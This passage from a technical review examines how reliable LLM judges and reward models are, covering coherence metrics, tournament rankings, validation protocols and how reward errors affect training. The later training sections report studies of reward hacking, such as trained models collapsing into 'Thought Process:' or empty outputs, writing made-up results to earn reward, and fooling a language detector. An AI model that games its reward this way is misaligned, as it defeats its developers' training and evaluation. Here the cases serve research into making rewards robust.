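Eight systems form 28 pairs, and reversing one pair changes tau by 0.071. So the repair put one more pair in the right order for Llama and one fewer for GPT-4o-mini, and made no net difference for the other two.

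Gupta and Kumar explain that cycles were rare overall, so there was little to repair. The limits of repair are clearest for Mistral Small, which ordered only 15 of the 28 pairs correctly, about as many as expected from guessing, even though nearly 96% of its triples were free of cycles. Its main problem was that it consistently preferred the wrong systems.

They also conclude that the cycles are random noise rather than systematic bias, but four judges and eight systems are too few to establish that. A ranking over 30 documents also hides most of what happens in any one of them. Repairing the cycles might matter more for a single document with many of them, although the judge's verdicts offer the least guidance on such documents. Gupta and Kumar recommend using cycles to find documents that people should check.

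### Rubrics, panels and debates

Feng and colleagues tried several other ways to make judges more coherent, but for these they report only IPI and TOV, not accuracy.

Using one fixed rubric per question reduced IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0% in relative terms, so an IPI of 0.388 would fall to about 0.326. If the judge was right on 80% of its stable pairs both before and after, its accuracy would rise from about 68% to 70%. The gain would be smaller if the newly stable pairs were harder than the rest, and accuracy could fall if the rubric rewarded the wrong things.

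On the hard tier, five of six fine-tuned judges were more coherent than the general models they came from, with IPIs 21% to 35% lower. The exception was JudgeLRM-3B, whose IPI rose from 0.687 to 0.757. Feng and colleagues suspect that it learned biases from its training data that the larger 7B version could resist. Even the best fine-tuned judge, Skywork-Critic, had an IPI of 0.440, worse than the 0.388 of Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model.

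Panels of three different models voting on each pair usually did a little better than their best member. On the easy tier, a panel of weaker models reduced IPI from 0.133 to 0.116. On the hard tier, the gains were only 2% for a strong panel and 4% for the weaker one. As with human annotators, voting cancels only the mistakes that members don't share.

Debate usually made the results worse. In these tests, copies of one model played roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist, and argued before reaching a verdict. Qwen3-4B's IPI rose from 0.129 to 0.334 on the easy tier and from 0.386 to 0.651 on the hard tier. Changing the roles, the number of rounds or the order of speaking didn't prevent this.

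Debate appeared to help only Qwen3-30B on the hard tier, where it reduced IPI from 0.649 to 0.518. But 0.649 is that judge's IPI when it gives no explanation. When it explained its verdicts without debate, its IPI was 0.413, which is better than with debate.

Running the rubrics, panels and debates on the labeled questions from LLMBar and RewardBench 2 would show whether any of them also changed accuracy.

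### Which changes affected accuracy

None of the changes improved accuracy while leaving coherence the same.

| Change | Coherence | Agreement with labels | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy human labels | Transitivity 81.1% → 91.9% | 64.3% → 70.3% | Both |
| REPAIR instead of noisy labels | Transitivity 91.9% → 95.4% | 70.3% → 70.1% | Coherence only |
| REPAIR with opposite questions, instead of noisy labels | Negation consistency 61.0% → 87.9% | 70.3% → 69.7% | Coherence only |
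| ELSPR | Answers in loops 64.3% → 50.5% | 66.5% → 67.1% | Coherence; accuracy uncertain |
| Averaging both orders in PairS | Order no longer matters | Rank correlation up 0.01–0.04 | Both |
| TrustJudge comparisons, Llama-3.1-70B | Incoherent sets 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% | Both, though a coin toss might explain the accuracy gain |
| Repairing a finished ranking | All cycles removed | One judge better, one worse, two unchanged | Coherence only |
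| One rubric per question | IPI down 16.1% | Not reported | Coherence; accuracy unknown |
| Fine-tuned judges in Sage | Better for five of six | Not reported | Coherence; accuracy unknown |
| Panels | IPI down 2–13% | Not reported | Coherence; accuracy unknown |
| Debate | Mostly worse | Not reported | Neither, as far as measured |

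## Choosing a judge for automated evaluation

Making a judge more coherent seldom makes it much more accurate, so developers still have to choose their judge carefully and use it in a way that limits the harm from its contradictions. That harm depends on the pipeline. For example, contradictory verdicts can change how models rank on a leaderboard.

### How the baseline affects a leaderboard

Many automated leaderboards save money by comparing every model with one fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval ranks each model by how often the judge prefers its answers to those of its baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. Adding a model takes only one set of comparisons, but the method assumes that another baseline would give the same order.

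Cycles break this assumption. Suppose a judge prefers model A to B on 60% of prompts, B to C on 60%, and C to A on 60%. If the baseline itself gets a score of 50%, the leaderboard looks like this:

| Baseline | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C (60%) | A (50%) | B (40%) |
| B | A (60%) | B (50%) | C (40%) |
| C | B (60%) | C (50%) | A (40%) |

Each model comes first with one baseline and last with another.

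Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for this effect among 20 real models in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They had GPT-4-Turbo judge every pair of models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and made 20 rankings, each with a different model as the baseline. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models kept their position from one ranking to another.

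Their main set-up produced no cycles between models, but rankings can change even without cycles. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won about half the time against the other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of the time. Small mismatches like this are enough to reorder models that are close together.

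Xu and colleagues attribute the unstable rankings to the judge's intransitive preferences. But even a perfectly coherent judge can produce rankings that depend on the baseline. Suppose it ranks the answers of models X and Y and two possible baselines like this:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem | X | Baseline 1 | Y | Baseline 2 |
| Prove a theorem | Y | Baseline 2 | X | Baseline 1 |

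X beats baseline 1 on both prompts and Y beats it on one, while Y beats baseline 2 on both and X beats it on one. The judge has a consistent ranking for each prompt, and the leaderboard changes only because the models are good at different things. The 20% and 61% figures therefore don't measure the judge's incoherence. Chance probably also explains some of the changes, since several of the models were close in quality.

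Strict cycles were rare on individual prompts. For three closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences violated transitivity on 8.5% of prompts, but most of these violations involved ties, which the researchers recorded when the judge's average preference was between 47.5% and 52.5%. Without that rule, the rate was 2.9%, or 23 prompts. On 22 of those 23 prompts, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of the judge's preferences.

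GPT-3.5-Turbo looked much worse, with violations on 21–23% of prompts, but its rate also fell to 2% or less without the rule about ties. Averaging over both answer orders had canceled much of its position bias and left mostly near-ties. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided these near-ties. If so, GPT-3.5-Turbo had few cycles because it applied the wrong criteria consistently.

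The judge's prompt also mattered. When GPT-4-Turbo had to explain its reasoning first, it became more consistent about order, but the number of prompts with violations rose from 23 to 47. When it could also declare ties, the number rose to 92. A checklist of criteria for each prompt left the number almost unchanged.

### Comparing every model with every other

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose is a round-robin tournament, which has no fixed baseline:

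1. The judge compares every pair of models on every prompt, in both orders.
2. The tester adds up the judge's preferences for each pair of models. If the judge gives A a 70% chance of being better on one prompt, A gets 0.7 of a win and B gets 0.3.
3. The tester fits a Bradley-Terry model to these results.
4. The tester ranks the models by strength.

When every model meets every other equally often, this gives the same order as ranking the models by their average win rate. In effect, the tournament averages over all possible baselines. In the three-model cycle above, each model has an average win rate of 50%, so the three tie, which is a fairer summary than putting any one of them first.

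A tournament spreads the ranking's dependence over many opponents, but the ranking still depends on which models take part. If the tester adds several models that A happens to beat easily, A can overtake B even though no verdict between A and B has changed.

The researchers tested whether the tournament improved the ranking by comparing it with Chatbot Arena's ranking of the same 20 models. They also tried length control, a statistical adjustment that estimates what the judge would prefer if the answers were equally long. The last column is calculated from the Kendall correlations and the 190 pairs that 20 models form.

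| Method | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the same order as on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0.814 | 0.632 | 155 |
| Round-robin | 0.854 | 0.684 | 160 |
| Fixed baseline, length control | 0.950 | 0.821 | 173 |
| Round-robin, length control | 0.964 | 0.863 | 177 |

Replacing the fixed baseline with a tournament put four or five more pairs in the right order, while length control corrected 17 or 18. Correcting for a preference for longer answers, which coherence tests can miss, therefore helped about four times as much. The comparison somewhat favors length control, because the Arena ranking had also been adjusted for style.

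Four or five pairs is a small gain. Without length control, the tournament also beat the fixed baseline on random subsets of the models, but these subsets all came from the same 20 models and used the same judge, GPT-4-Turbo. That judge is now old, and many of the 2026 judges that Norman and colleagues tested rarely change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. A tournament might therefore improve a current leaderboard by less, although it would still help when models are good at different things.

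### A cheaper tournament

A round-robin with 20 models requires 190 pairings, compared with 19 for a fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues queried the judge four times per prompt for each pairing, twice in each order, so the tournament used about 612,000 queries instead of 61,000. Adding a model also takes more queries as the leaderboard grows, because the new model must be compared with every model already on it.

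They therefore designed a shorter version called SWIM (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking). It borrows from Swiss-system tournaments, which are common in chess and pair players who have similar scores. A new model joins the ranking as follows:

1. The judge compares it with a randomly chosen model from the ranking, on every prompt.
2. The tester refits the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the newcomer a provisional strength.
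3. The newcomer next faces the model closest to it in strength, among those it hasn't yet met.
4. The tester repeats steps 2 and 3 until the newcomer has met about log₂(*M*) opponents, where *M* is the number of models already in the ranking.

When a new model is added to a ranking of 100, it is compared with seven of them instead of all 100. A tester without an existing ranking starts with one model and adds the others one at a time. This takes 65 comparisons for 20 models, compared with 190 in a full round-robin, and 567 for 100 models, compared with 4,950.

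SWIM's rankings matched the human ranking almost exactly as well as the full tournament's did. The researchers compared the two only without length control, so it is less clear how well SWIM would do in the set-up that gave the best results. Most of SWIM's comparisons are also between closely matched models, where judges contradict themselves most, but averaging over hundreds of prompts should limit the effect of these contradictions.

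### Choosing judges without labels

A tournament makes better use of a judge, but the tester still has to choose the judge. Feng and colleagues propose using Sage to choose it, because Sage needs no labels. As evidence, they report that the width of the confidence intervals on Arena-Hard-Auto correlates with a judge's IPI (0.637) and TOV (0.604).

If these figures cover the same thirteen judges as Sage's other comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.13 to 0.88, so the link could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

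The link is also with precision rather than correctness. A tester can narrow the intervals from almost any judge by adding prompts, with four times as many prompts roughly halving the width, but this doesn't make the judge more accurate.

Sage's main advantage is its low price. The estimate of under $7 per run is for a model priced at about $0.15 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Sage is still cheap with Claude Opus 4.6, which Norman and colleagues list at $5 per million input tokens. A run on the hard tier uses about 37 million input tokens, so the input alone would cost about $190.

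The estimate of about $82,000 for human verdicts is less useful as a comparison. Feng and colleagues multiply $4.20 per comparison (an average of 1,911 tokens at $0.0022 per token) by the 19,500 verdicts in a run, but testing a judge doesn't require that many human verdicts. At the same rate, 400 pairs with three labels each would cost about $5,000, and the tester could reuse the labels for every later judge. With 400 pairs, the standard error of a judge's agreement is about two percentage points.

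### Auto-PRE's qualification exam

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-PRE*, also select judges without human labels, but their method tests more than coherence. Candidate models take an exam, and those that pass form a panel whose combined verdict decides each comparison. The exam has three parts:

- **Consistency.** The score is the judge's order consistency.
- **Pertinence.** The judge compares a relevant but less polished answer with a well-written answer to a slightly different question. For example, if the question asks for the best fantasy football platform, the polished answer might recommend a fantasy baseball app. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the relevant answer.
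- **Self-confidence.** The judge compares answers from two models of very unequal ability, then answers from two models of similar ability. It passes if it is more confident on the easier set.

Unlike the consistency test, which checks coherence, the pertinence test checks correctness. The researchers build each pair so that they know which answer should win, which gives them curated labels without annotators. The test can catch a judge that passes the consistency test by always preferring polished writing.

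The pass mark for consistency and pertinence is the average score of all the candidates. Whether a judge passes therefore depends on the other candidates, and adding weak ones makes passing easier. Even if every candidate were poor, some would probably still pass.

Chen and colleagues tested seven candidate judges, from small open models such as Vicuna 7B to GPT-4, on news summaries, open-ended questions and dialogue. The table shows the percentage of each panel's pairwise verdicts that matched human annotations.

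| Judge or panel | Summaries | Questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven candidates | 74.0 | 75.4 | 74.1 |
| Selected by consistency only | 73.8 | 76.6 | 80.5 |
| Selected by all three tests | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.6 |
| Selected by human labels | 74.2 | 78.0 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4 alone | 73.7 | 78.2 | 80.9 |

Selecting judges by consistency alone helped a lot on dialogue, a little on questions and not at all on summaries. On dialogue, it removed three weak models that each agreed with people only 50–63% of the time, but a developer was unlikely to choose these over GPT-4 anyway.

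The full exam did best on all three tasks, slightly beating selection by human labels. On summaries, it passed the same four models as the consistency test, and on dialogue it passed the same three models as the human labels. Its gains of just under one point in those two cases must therefore come from weighting the judges' votes by their exam scores, rather than from the choice of judges.

The best panel was also less than a point better than GPT-4 alone on every task. It reduced favoritism more clearly. When the researchers compared summaries by GPT-3.5-Turbo and ChatGLM2-6B, GPT-4 picked GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 84% of the cases where people had preferred the other summary or called a tie. The best panel did so in 65% of them. A swap test wouldn't catch this bias. The exam contributed little to the reduction, because the panel of all seven candidates already picked GPT-3.5-Turbo's summary in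 only 68% of these cases.

The automatic exam cost less than $1, while an exam based on human labels cost about $115. The $115 is a small price for a direct check of correctness, and it is a much better guide than $82,000 to what a developer would pay for labels.

### A validation protocol

Norman and colleagues recommend testing for both agreement and coherence before using a judge. Their "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" has five steps:

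1. **Correct for chance.** Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to the match rate, and treat it as the main result.
2. **Swap positions.** Show each pair in both orders and report how far the first position's share of wins is from 50%.
3. **Repeat.** Run the same comparisons at least three times at temperature zero. Turn off caching, which would otherwise return stored verdicts instead of new ones.
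4. **Use at least two benchmarks.** One should have labels based on preference and the other labels based on correctness.
5. **Check stable judges for bias.** If repeat reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The order of the steps is sensible, but step 2 should not rely on average position bias alone, because a judge that favors the first answer on some pairs and the second on others can have an average near zero. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 on MT-Bench, yet its verdict changed on 18% of pairs when the answers swapped places. The tester should also report the percentage of verdicts that change, since it comes from the same queries.

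Step 5 has the same weakness. GPT-4o-mini passes it on MT-Bench, with a repeat reliability of 0.959 and a position bias of 0.047, but swapping the answers changed more than a third of its verdicts on JudgeBench's harder pairs. A tester should therefore run the swap test on answers as close in quality as those the judge will compare in use.

The protocol doesn't test transitivity. That is reasonable for a pipeline that only compares two answers at a time. If the pipeline ranks several answers to each prompt, the tester should also count cycles, and count them separately for each prompt, because Gupta and Kumar found that some judges' cycles were concentrated in a few documents.

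Developers should also run the tests themselves, with the exact prompt and settings they plan to use, rather than rely on published results. Norman and colleagues used one prompt template and only English text, and they turned off or restricted the models' built-in reasoning. Companies can update a hosted model without announcing it, and a judge that passed once might later behave differently, so developers should repeat the tests from time to time.

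### A choice between two judges

Suppose a developer has run these tests on two judges that never declare ties. The figures here are invented. Judge P agrees with people on 82% of pairs, averaged over both orders, but reverses its verdict on 30% of pairs when the answers swap places. Judge Q agrees on 78% and reverses on 8%. By the agreement formula, P agrees with people on about 96% of the pairs where its verdict stays the same, and Q on about 80%.

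In the first pipeline, the developer asks the judge about every pair twice and sends the pair to a person if the verdicts conflict. For every 1,000 pairs:

| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders, and right | 670 | 740 |
| Same verdict in both orders, but wrong | 30 | 180 |
| Sent to a person | 300 | 80 |

If the people who settle the remaining pairs are right 90% of the time, the pipeline gets 940 pairs right with P and 812 with Q. At Lambert's estimate of about a dollar per human comparison, P costs about $220 more and avoids 128 mistakes. P suits this pipeline much better because its verdicts conflict on most of the pairs it would get wrong, so the developer knows which pairs to check. Q makes 180 mistakes that a swap test can't reveal.

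P would still be better if the developer could afford only 80 human verdicts. By tossing a coin for the other 220 conflicting pairs, they would get about 852 pairs right, 40 more than with Q.

The second pipeline has to decide each pair with a single query, so it can't detect conflicts. If the developer randomizes the order of the answers, P is right 82% of the time and Q 78%. P is the better choice despite its lower order consistency, because the 82% already includes the errors caused by its reversals.

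Q is safer if the order is fixed. Suppose the pipeline always shows a new model's answer first and the old model's second, and both judges pick the first answer on every unstable pair. The new model is actually worse and deserves to win only 40% of the time. If the unstable pairs are otherwise typical, the judges would report these win rates for it:

| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Order randomized | 44% | 44% |
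| New model always first | 59% | 48% |

With a fixed order, P would lead the developer to replace the old model with a worse one, while Q would narrowly get the comparison right. P would still match more of the individual labels, by 79% to 77%, so the developer couldn't detect the problem from agreement on single pairs. Randomizing the order solves the problem at no extra cost, so Q is the better choice only when the order can't be randomized.

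With 400 labeled pairs, the standard error of each judge's overall agreement is about two points, so P's four-point lead could be due to chance. The 16-point gap on stable pairs is far too large for that. The developer therefore has enough labels to choose a judge for the pipeline that uses people, but not for the single-query one.

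## Choosing a judge or reward model for training

Training a model on a judge's verdicts makes it write more of whatever the judge scores highly, whereas an evaluation leaves the model's answers unchanged. In training, a rare mistake by the judge can therefore do more harm than a common one if the model can learn to trigger it.

### Why a reward model always passes a transitivity test

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, so its preferences can't form a cycle. It will therefore always pass a transitivity test, even if its scores are poor.

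Cycles and similar contradictions can come back if the developer uses the scores differently:

- If a scoring judge draws a fresh random score for every comparison, three equally good answers will form a cycle a quarter of the time.
- If the developer treats gaps of less than one point as ties, scores of 7.0, 7.6 and 8.2 give two ties and one win, which breaks transitivity.
- If three reward models vote on each pair, their majority verdicts can form a Condorcet cycle. Averaging their scores avoids this.

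In ordinary use, testers can best find a reward model's contradictions by comparing its scores for two versions of the same answer.

### Rewording the answer

*reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark from Meta, changes the inputs to a reward model in ways that shouldn't affect their meaning or which answer is better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which also uses the benchmark, counts 28 such changes. They include paraphrasing the text, converting it to speech and back, and making edits specific to code, mathematics or safety questions.

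Leading reward models became much less accurate, and some fell well below chance. Random errors would only lower accuracy to chance, so in those cases the change must have led the model to favor the worse answer.

A drop is not always a mistake by the reward model, because converting text to speech and back can garble an answer, which may then deserve a lower score. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would pass any rewording test, so testers also have to measure accuracy.

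*reWordBench* also trains reward models to give paraphrases similar scores. This roughly halved the loss of accuracy from rewording on one difficult set of chat questions, and also helped with changes other than paraphrasing.

A judge's sensitivity to wording matters more in training than its sensitivity to answer order, because the model being trained controls its wording. If the developer randomizes the order of the answers, position bias adds noise without favoring any kind of answer. But if bullet points raise the score, the model can learn to use them in every answer.

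In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies on faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a case in which researchers trained a model against a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

### Scores that contradict comparisons

A developer who uses a judge in training can have it score answers or compare them. Feng and colleagues found that the two methods often give conflicting results, especially on Sage's hard tier.

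How often a judge's scores match its comparisons also depends on the subject. On the easy tier, Gemini-2.5-Flash's scores matched its comparisons on 77% of pairs for precise instructions but only 31% for safety. On the hard tier, Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores matched its comparisons on 51% of pairs for mathematics and 21% for staying on topic.

Tied scores probably explain many of these mismatches. Landesberg had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100, but the model used only about 20 different values and gave both answers the same score in 67% of comparable pairs.

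Ties and contradictions have different effects in training. Many developers use GRPO, which samples several answers to one prompt and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If every answer gets an 8, the model learns nothing from that prompt, right or wrong. If the scores favor answer A while the comparisons favor answer B, training on at least one of them would push the model in the wrong direction. Sage's match rate combines ties and contradictions, so a developer should count them separately.

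### Two judges that are right equally often

Suppose two judges each match people on 80% of pairs, and that the human labels are all correct.

The noisy judge has a 20% chance of error each time it answers, whatever the pair. In 20% of pairs, exactly one answer has an invented reference, and people always prefer the other answer. The biased judge always prefers the answer with the invented reference in those pairs, and it gets every other pair right.

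| | Noisy judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| A single verdict is right | 80% | 80% |
| Two runs give the same verdict | 68% | 100% |
| The majority of five runs is right | 94% | 80% |

Two runs of the noisy judge agree when both are right (0.8² = 64%) or both are wrong (0.2² = 4%). A majority vote of five runs is right when at least three runs are right. Asking the biased judge repeatedly doesn't improve its accuracy, because it makes the same mistakes every time.

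A developer who chose by repeat stability would pick the biased judge, which is the worse one to train with. The noisy judge prefers the better answer 80% of the time in every kind of pair, so on average it pushes the model in the right direction, though more weakly than a perfect judge would. The biased judge rewards invented references every time.

If 11% of the model's answers contain an invented reference, about 20% of random pairs have exactly one such answer. Picking the best of four answers with the biased judge raises the share with an invented reference from 11% to 37%, and picking the best of 16 raises it to 85%. Training can repeat this kind of selection thousands of times.

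The biased judge's agreement with people then changes in an unexpected way:

| Answers with an invented reference | Pairs with exactly one | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 82% |
| 99% | 2% | 98% |

Once nearly all of the trained model's answers contain an invented reference, the judge rarely has to choose between an answer with one and an answer without, so its preference for invented references rarely affects its choice. A developer who tested the judge on pairs of these answers would find almost perfect agreement with people, although the model had become much worse. To notice the problem, the developer would have to compare these answers with ones from before training or check answers individually.

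### What the example assumes

The noisy judge's errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, but real judges make more errors on close pairs. Suppose a judge is always right on 60% of pairs and guesses at random on the other 40%, which are the close ones. It is also right 80% of the time, but taking the majority of five runs doesn't raise its accuracy, because the majority of five random guesses is still a random guess. Training on its judgments wouldn't push the model towards any particular error, but the model would learn nothing about the close pairs.

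*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that language models that check answers make errors that are neither uniform nor independent. Most real judges are therefore both noisy and biased, and the developer has to find out how noisy and how biased a given judge is.

Asking a judge the same question several times reveals only some of its errors, because every run can repeat an error caused by the prompt's wording. Using several different judges also helps less than one might hope. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

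Labels show more directly where the errors are. In Zhu's test of Claude Haiku 4.5, five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the model's 85 errors. A developer could rewrite those five items before training.

### Random and systematic errors in real training

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of random and systematic errors in the reward. The researchers trained two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. A program can check these answers perfectly, so they could add specific errors to the reward and still measure each model's true accuracy.

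| Error in the reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors at a moderate rate | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

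A test of repeat stability would catch only the random errors. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct reward, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

The two words had such different effects because of what the model wrote along with them. Answers starting with "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum properly, while answers mentioning "python" usually contained some code and a made-up result, so rewarding "python" also rewarded made-up results.

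Egashira and colleagues measure this with "conditional advantage", which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing a trigger really are. If a trigger was common at the start and appeared in bad answers, training tended to collapse. If a common trigger appeared in good answers, accuracy stopped improving too early. Rare triggers that appeared in bad answers mostly disappeared before the model could exploit them.

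The reward's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained model performed. In one test, the reward accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or too low. Restricting it to accept errors in only one direction reduced its mistakes at the start of training but made the final result worse, probably because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Systematic errors aren't always harmful. One reward rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. Training was slower, but the models recovered. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. The biased judge in the example is dangerous because its systematic errors reward a bad habit that the model already has.

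These experiments used simple arithmetic and artificial errors, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with real judges. In one case, a judge tended to accept answers that merely opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers the judge accepted.

### How much random error training can tolerate

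For rewards that only mark answers right or wrong, a short formula shows why random errors do less harm. If the reward accepts a share *f* of wrong answers and rejects a share *m* of correct ones, then on average:

reward = *f* + (1 − *f* − *m*) × true reward

Methods such as GRPO subtract the group's average, so the standalone *f* cancels out and the factor in brackets remains. If both error rates are 20%, the factor is 0.6, so the signal is weaker but still in the right direction. If both are 50%, the factor is zero and the model learns nothing. If both are above 50%, the factor is negative and training makes the model worse.

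Gupta and Joshi report results that roughly fit this. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, which the formula doesn't predict. In another study, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3 to 5 points. Accepting wrong answers also did more harm than rejecting correct ones, even when the factor was the same.

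One study in the review found that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. According to the formula, purely random errors at 81% accuracy should only have slowed training. Those judges' errors were therefore probably at least partly systematic, though a fixed training budget and other details of the set-up can also make a model worse when random errors would otherwise only slow its training.

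### Preference models that allow cycles

Some researchers have dropped the single score so that training can handle preferences that form cycles. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) use a preference model that estimates the probability that people prefer one answer to another. They treat training as a game in which two copies of the chatbot each try to write the preferred answer. The goal is the game's Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no alternative beats more than half the time.

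Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A has the highest average win rate, at 65%, so a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would rank it first. A chatbot trained hard to maximize that reward would always answer A, although 60% of people prefer C to A.

At the Nash equilibrium, the chatbot instead answers A one sixth of the time, B one sixth and C two thirds. Against this mixture, A, B and C each win half the time, so the chatbot would gain nothing by switching to any one of them.

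This avoids forcing a ranking onto preferences that don't have one, but the result can look strange. The chatbot gives answer B one time in six, even though 90% of people prefer answer A. A developer may reasonably prefer the answer with the best average to a random mixture that no other answer can beat.

Comparing answers in pairs also takes more compute than scoring them one at a time. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 calls to a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 120 calls to a preference model, or 240 if each pair is compared in both orders. Scoring each answer separately also avoids the position bias that a preference model can have because it sees two answers at once.

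*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a method that reduces some of these problems. It samples several answers from the model being trained and rewards each according to the share of the others it beats, which requires only one copy of the model.

Other researchers give each answer several numbers instead of one. For example, a model can represent each answer as an arrow on a flat surface and prefer whichever of two answers lies clockwise of the other. Three evenly spaced arrows then form a cycle, so the preferences are not transitive, but they remain order-consistent because swapping two answers never changes the verdict.

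None of these methods can distinguish a real cycle in people's preferences from one caused by a judge's mistake. If a judge's cycles come from shifting standards, a Nash method will preserve them. Cycles also seem to be rarer than shared biases, such as a preference for long answers. A Nash method would learn those biases as faithfully as an ordinary reward model would.

### Training a judge to agree with itself

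Another approach uses consistency as the training signal. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judge as A Judge*, introduce a method called ConsJudge for systems that answer questions with the help of retrieved documents. It works in four steps:

1. The judge sees a question, the correct answer and several candidate answers. It explains which candidate is best and which is worst.
2. It does this eight times, each time with a different mix of criteria, such as completeness and freedom from made-up facts.
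3. A separate model converts each written judgment into a vector and measures how similar it is to the others.
4. The judge learns to prefer the judgment most similar to the rest over the one least similar.

The researchers then used the judge to choose training examples for a question-answering model. The table gives that model's average score on six tasks.

| Model in training | Judge | Ordinary judge | ConsJudge |
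|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM (2.4B) | Llama 3 8B | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| MiniCPM (2.4B) | Qwen2.5 14B | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 63.6 | 65.7 |

ConsJudge helped in all three cases, though only the last gain exceeded one point. It also beat judges trained to copy a stronger model's verdicts. That comparison is better evidence for consistency than one with an untrained judge.

However, the judge always has the correct answer, which gives it a reliable standard outside its own verdicts. The method also measures how similar the judgments' text is, which only indirectly shows whether their verdicts match. If all eight prompts produce the same bias, the most typical judgment will contain it, and training will reinforce it. A language model graded two of the six tasks, so the result partly depends on another judge.

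### Replacing human labels with coherent ones

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, go further and produce the labels themselves from coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels that scores well on two tests:

- **Mutual predictability.** When the model sees all the other labeled examples, it should find each remaining label likely.
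- **Logical consistency.** The labels shouldn't contradict one another. For example, A can't be better than B while B is better than A.

Labeling every example "true" would pass the first test alone, because each label would then be easy to predict from the rest. The second test rules out some uninformative labelings like this. The method starts with a few random labels, adds or changes labels one at a time, and keeps most changes that improve the total score. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

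Training on the generated labels worked about as well as training on curated labels and better than training on crowdworkers' labels. The tasks were checking mathematical solutions, judging whether answers are truthful, and comparing chatbot answers. The method also produced a reward model for a version of Anthropic's Claude, and the assistant trained with that reward model did at least as well overall as one trained with human labels.

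Coherence can't identify the right standard, but the method can use it to bring out a standard that the language model already has. The model has learned from human writing what "true" and "helpful" usually mean, so labels that follow those meanings are easy for it to predict.

The method fails when the model hasn't already learned the right standard. In one test, the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. It also can't learn what a particular group of users wants if that differs from the standard the model has already learned. It is hard to use with long answers because many examples must fit into the model's input at once. Labels based on a systematic error in the model could also be very coherent.

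### What happens when training continues

A simpler version of this idea uses repeat stability as the reward. The model answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward.

Rewarding answers that match the model's most common answer can work even when that answer is usually wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which only 37% of the most common answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. If the model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them don't match the most common answer, so they correctly get no reward. In that study, the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%.

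The improvement doesn't last in longer training on larger datasets. In one study, every reward of this kind eventually made the model collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising as the model's answers became more consistent but less often correct.

A few outside labels can prevent this collapse. In one experiment, labeling 20% of the problems was enough, but only when the researchers chose which ones to label. Labeling the same number at random didn't help. A developer who uses coherence to save money on labels should therefore spend some of the savings on labeling the cases where the model's consensus is most doubtful.

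### Which tests predict best-of-*N* results

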